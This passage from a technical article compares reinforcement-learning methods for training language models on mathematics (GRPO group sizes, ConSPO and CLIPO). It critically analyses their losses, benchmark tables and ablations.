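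Pairs may work less well on difficult problems because they are less likely to contain both a right and a wrong answer. If the model solves a problem 5 percent of the time, a group of two contains both in 9.5 percent of cases, and a group of 16 in 56 percent. Wu and colleagues reply that eight groups of two are as likely to include a correct answer as one group of 16. This is true when the total number of samples is equal, but in the main experiment training with pairs used only an eighth as many samples as training with groups of 16. The results on AIME 2025, their hardest test, are mixed. Given 32 attempts per question, DS-1.5B solved 47 percent after training with pairs and 56 percent after training with groups of 16, but Qwen-7B trained on MATH did better with pairs, at 39 percent compared with 34.

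Other studies found more benefit from large groups. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4 to 32 on 7-billion-parameter models. Models trained with the largest groups learned most from a given number of prompts, and small groups were preferable only when computation was scarce. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that training fluctuated more with groups of two than with groups of four or eight. So two answers per prompt are enough for the method to work, but may not be the best choice when plenty of computation is available.

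### ConSPO: weighting the comparisons within a group

Contrastive Sequence-level Policy Optimization (ConSPO), the method proposed in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective*, starts from the same rewriting of GRPO and changes two things. GRPO's objective scores an answer by how much its token probabilities have changed since the model sampled it. ConSPO uses the average log-probability per token, s, which shows how likely the answer is now. It also replaces GRPO's fixed weights with a loss that should concentrate on wrong answers that the model still finds likely. For each correct answer,

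loss = −τ × log [ exp((s − m)/τ) / ( exp((s − m)/τ) + sum of exp(s_j/τ) over the wrong answers j ) ]

The negatives are the wrong answers to the same prompt, and other correct answers don't appear in the sum. The margin m rises from 0 to 0.01 early in training, so a correct answer has to lead by slightly more. Like CPO's comparison term, the loss compares probabilities without a reference model.

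The table shows average scores on seven mathematics tests, or on four for Llama-3.2-3B. The distilled models, marked R1, learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Best other method | ConSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.0 | 42.8 | 44.4 |
| R1 Qwen-7B | 47.7 | 55.1 | 55.4 | 57.5 |
| R1 Llama-8B | 38.8 | 49.1 | 49.9 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 18.4 | 30.3 | 31.9 | 34.0 |
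| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.9 | 27.4 | 28.6 | 29.2 |
| R1 Qwen-32B | – | 60.2 | – | 63.0 |

ConSPO beat GRPO by 1.8 to 4.4 points on all six models. A lead this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the researchers tested every 100 steps and reported each method's best result, which inflates all the scores.

It is less clear that the gain comes from singling out likely wrong answers. The temperature τ was 10, which makes the loss treat wrong answers almost equally. Even a large gap of 0.5 in average log-probability per token changes their relative weight by only 5 percent. The loss changes the weight of whole groups much more. When scores are nearly equal, the total push on the correct answers is n/(n + 1), where n is the number of wrong answers. In a group of eight, this is 0.88 with one correct answer and 0.50 with seven, whereas GRPO gives both groups 0.33. ConSPO therefore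 gives hard prompts more weight than easy ones, which may explain part of its advantage.

The ablations on the smallest R1 model fit this reading but don't prove it. Replacing the new loss with a plain difference between right and wrong answers, weighted as in GRPO, lowered the average from 44.4 to 42.7. Going back to GRPO's scores instead lowered it to 43.4, and removing the margin lowered it to 44.1. The first test changed the weights of both answers and groups, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

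### CLIPO: rewarding correct answers that resemble each other

A checker that looks only at the final result gives full marks to a solution that reaches the correct result through faulty reasoning. In *CLIPO*, Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2026) try to detect such solutions without checking the steps. They assume that sound solutions to a problem resemble one another, while mistakes vary.

CLIPO adds a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of each answer into an embedding. For every correct answer, it randomly draws another correct answer to the same prompt and measures how similar the two are compared with the rest of the group. The negatives are the wrong answers and the remaining correct ones. CLIPO multiplies the resulting contrastive loss by −0.2, limits the product to no lower than −0.5, and adds it to the reward. A correct answer therefore gets a reward between 0.5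 and 1, and a wrong one keeps 0. GRPO then computes advantages as usual.

Suppose two of four answers are right and have contrastive losses of 0.5 and 2. Their rewards become 0.9 and 0.6, and their advantages become 1.35 and 0.58. Plain GRPO would give both an advantage of +1. The wrong answers get −0.96 each. CLIPO needs at least two correct answers and one wrong one, so it doesn't help when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong.

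| Model and training problems | Tests | GRPO | GRPO with CLIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 8, mathematics and general knowledge | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH | 6, mathematics | 42.3 | 43.6 |
| R1 Qwen-7B, MATH | 6, mathematics | 62.4 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH | 6, mathematics | 23.1 | 24.4 |

CLIPO's gains of 0.5 to 1.4 points are smaller than ConSPO's. The largest improvement on a single test was 3.4 points, on a harder version of the GSM8K school problems. CLIPO also raised the averages of three other algorithms by 0.1 to 1.2 points. But scores fell in 16 of the 56 comparisons on individual tests across both Qwen2.5 models and all four algorithms.

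Freezing the added layer removed about 70 percent of the gain on both Qwen2.5 models, so what the layer learned seems to matter. But these tests grade final answers, so they can't show whether the reasoning became sounder. Another risk of the assumption is that CLIPO would give an unusual but valid proof a lower reward than a standard solution, because the proof looks different from the common ones.

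### What fresh samples and computed rewards change

The equivalence between GRPO and DPO holds for one update on a given set of answers. Over a whole training run, the two methods behave differently because GRPO keeps sampling new answers. If bad answers become more likely during DPO, as they did in the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, the fixed pairs may contain nothing to correct them. Under GRPO, a bad answer that becomes more likely will soon appear among the samples, where the checker can score it low and the next update can make it less likely again. GRPO's negatives are also answers that the model itself writes, which avoids the problems caused by pushing down text that was already improbable.

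Computed rewards carry different information from preferences. A judge can rank two flawed essays, and DPO can learn from the ranking, but a checker gives two wrong solutions the same zero even if one is nearly correct. A preference pair, however, doesn't show whether both answers are wrong. A checker's reward of 1 means the same thing on every prompt, so the rewards averaged over a batch of mathematics problems are at least comparable.

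This benefit disappears when the score comes from a reward model trained on preferences, as in the chat experiment by Hu and colleagues. Such scores may not be comparable across prompts, because preferences between answers to the same prompt don't determine the overall level of that prompt's scores. Subtracting the group mean removes this arbitrary level, while subtracting the batch mean leaves it in the advantages as noise.
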